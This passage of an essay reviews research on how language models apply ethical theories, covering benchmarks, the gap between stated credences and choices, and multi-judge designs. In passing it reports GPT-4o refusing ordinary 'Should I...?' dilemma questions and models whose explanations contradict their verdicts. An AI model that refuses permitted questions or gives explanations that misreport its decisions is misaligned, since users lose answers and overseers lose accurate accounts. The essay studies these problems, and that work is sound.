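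In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, and told each model to answer as an ethics expert guided by a named ethical theory. They also checked whether each answer contradicted the model's own explanation.

| Outlook named in the prompt | Models pull the lever | Answer contradicts explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
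| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Familial loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Naming deontology lowered the average rate of pulling by only 3 points, but it produced the most contradictions. When the stakes were high, the models' answers often included both a rule against harming innocent people and a decision to pull the lever. A deontologist can allow exceptions for high stakes without contradiction, but the explanation should mention those exceptions.

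The models also disagreed with one another when answering under the same named theory. When the only way to save five people was to sacrifice oneself, 69% of the answers under deontology favoured doing so. Under utilitarianism, 29% favoured killing a cat to save five lobsters. Each model had to supply its own weight for a lobster's welfare. However, Ding and colleagues asked each question only once, so some of the disagreement may be random.

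*MoReBench* (2025) compares how well 14 models reason under more precisely named theories. Experts in moral philosophy listed the points a good answer should contain for 30 scenarios per theory. The average scores out of 100 were 65.9 for Kantian deontology and 64.8 for Bentham's act utilitarianism, but 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for David Gauthier's contractarianism. Individual models' scores on virtue ethics ranged from 27.9 to 74.7. A system that gave these theories equal credence would therefore represent some of them better than others.

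A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasoned badly, since it may have made good points that the experts left out. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether tests like this one are sensitive enough to detect abilities that models already have.

The wording of a question can also mislead researchers who infer a theory from a model's verdicts. An earlier study found that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than a model trained to reason at length. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) traced this difference to refusals. GPT-4o often declined to answer the question "Should I...?", and a refusal can look like a deontological verdict. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested tended to give utilitarian answers.

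None of these studies keeps a named theory fixed while changing only the wording. A test could take one version of a theory, such as Bentham's utilitarianism, and write ten definitions that philosophers agree are equivalent. Each model would judge a hundred cases several times under every definition. If changing the definition altered the verdicts no more often than repeating the same definition did, the prompts would specify a single theory, at least for that model. Comparing verdicts across models would then show whether it was the same theory in each.

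### Stated credences and actual choices

Even if models could apply each theory reliably, a model's reported credences in the theories might be unrelated to what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' answers to general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports a systematic gap between stated principles and applied judgements. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asks models to place themselves among ethical frameworks. This is the closest research, but none of it tests whether credences in named theories predict choices.

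A proper test would need the models' scores for the options as well as their credences in the theories, because choices alone can't show whether a theory has a high credence or its scores use a large unit. Researchers could ask a model, in several fresh conversations, for its credence in each theory and in "none of these". In other conversations, they would ask how much better one option in a dilemma is than another on each theory, using a shared unit. They would then present the same dilemmas without mentioning theories and record the model's choices.

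Suppose a model reports credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Option A is better than option B by 5 units according to utilitarianism and worse by 6 according to deontology. Under the stated credences, A's expected value is higher than B's by 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, but under equal credences it is lower by 0.5. If the stated credences predicted the model's choices in many such cases no better than equal credences did, we would learn little from them about how the model decides. We could also give the model a good argument against utilitarianism. Its stated credence in utilitarianism should then fall, and its choices should change mainly where the two theories disagree.

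### Models without a list

Most language models give moral advice without an explicit list of theories, and some developers prefer this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open factual ones. It wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework, and to take moral intuitions seriously as evidence even when they are hard to justify systematically. The constitution gives no credences in utilitarianism or deontology.

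The constitution does set a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, which apply whatever arguments anyone offers, much like Yaacov's threshold. Under the constitution, Claude should also keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, even when its reasoning leads to an unusual moral conclusion. This default hedges against mistakes in moral reasoning, including those that come from a theory nobody has listed.

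There is little evidence that language models have calibrated uncertainty about ethical theories. Before Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, Ding and colleagues found that Claude models tended to cite several ethical theories in their explanations. *MoReBench* describes their reasoning as often detached and inclined towards compromise. Mentioning several theories is compatible with calibrated uncertainty but doesn't demonstrate it. Calibration is also hard to test in ethics. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, but there is no record of moral truths to check a model's credences against. Researchers could at least check whether a model's credences in a moral claim and its denial add up to 1, and whether they stay the same when the question is reworded.

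Other research suggests that models are too decisive. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing who should receive a kidney were undecided far less often than people, even when they could choose to flip a coin. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for dilemmas about self-driving cars, where models had almost fixed preferences and people's were more graded. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues found that making models less confident in moral dilemmas brought their decisions closer to people's.

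But a model can choose decisively while still being uncertain. Someone who is 60% confident that A is better, with equal stakes either way, should choose A every time. The graded preferences in large surveys also partly reflect disagreement among respondents rather than doubt within each one, so a model that always sides with the majority will look extreme by comparison, whatever its credences.

The reverse mistake is to infer moral uncertainty from how often a model changes its answer. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most models were highly uncertain in ambiguous scenarios, while a group of models with clearer preferences still split their answers about 80% to 20%. Such a split could reflect moral doubt, sensitivity to wording, or randomness in text generation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends", which separates some of these cases,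 but "depends" may reflect either moral uncertainty or only a need for more facts.

### Inspecting a list or trusting a judgement

An explicit list of theories lets people see and change parts of a decision, which they can't do with a single overall verdict. If AMULED's car ignores a trapped grandmother, its designers can compare the five judges' scores, read their reasons and rewrite the consequentialist prompt. But they can't inspect how a judge reached its score, which comes from the same kind of learned judgement as any other answer from the model. The written reasons are not a reliable guide either, since the robot explained why it shouldn't wake a baby and then woke it.

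Learned judgement can take in considerations that no one listed, though it often misses them. For each dilemma in *MoReBench*'s main set, the experts wrote roughly 23 criteria, many of them specific to that case. The models' written reasoning met between 32% and 69% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations. The models did slightly worse at explaining how the considerations fit together. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that few studies test whether a model recognises when it needs more information before judging.

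Some designs also let the model choose the method for handling moral uncertainty. The prompt in *MET* (2026) offers several, including committing to one framework, weighing theories by their credibility and choosing the least harmful outcome. These methods can recommend different acts, so a model that picks a new one for each situation could end up picking whichever supports the answer it was already likely to give. Requiring the model to choose a method before seeing the case would prevent this, but would make it somewhat less flexible.

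Dubey and colleagues recommend their system only for routine, low-stakes tasks, alongside human oversight. For more serious decisions, a list of theories may be more useful as a check than as the decision rule. A model could first reach an overall judgement without the list, then be prompted separately for how a Kantian, a utilitarian and others would see the same act. If any of these answers conflicted strongly with the judgement, a person could review the decision. AMULED's weighting, by contrast, gives the least influence to the judge that disagrees most.
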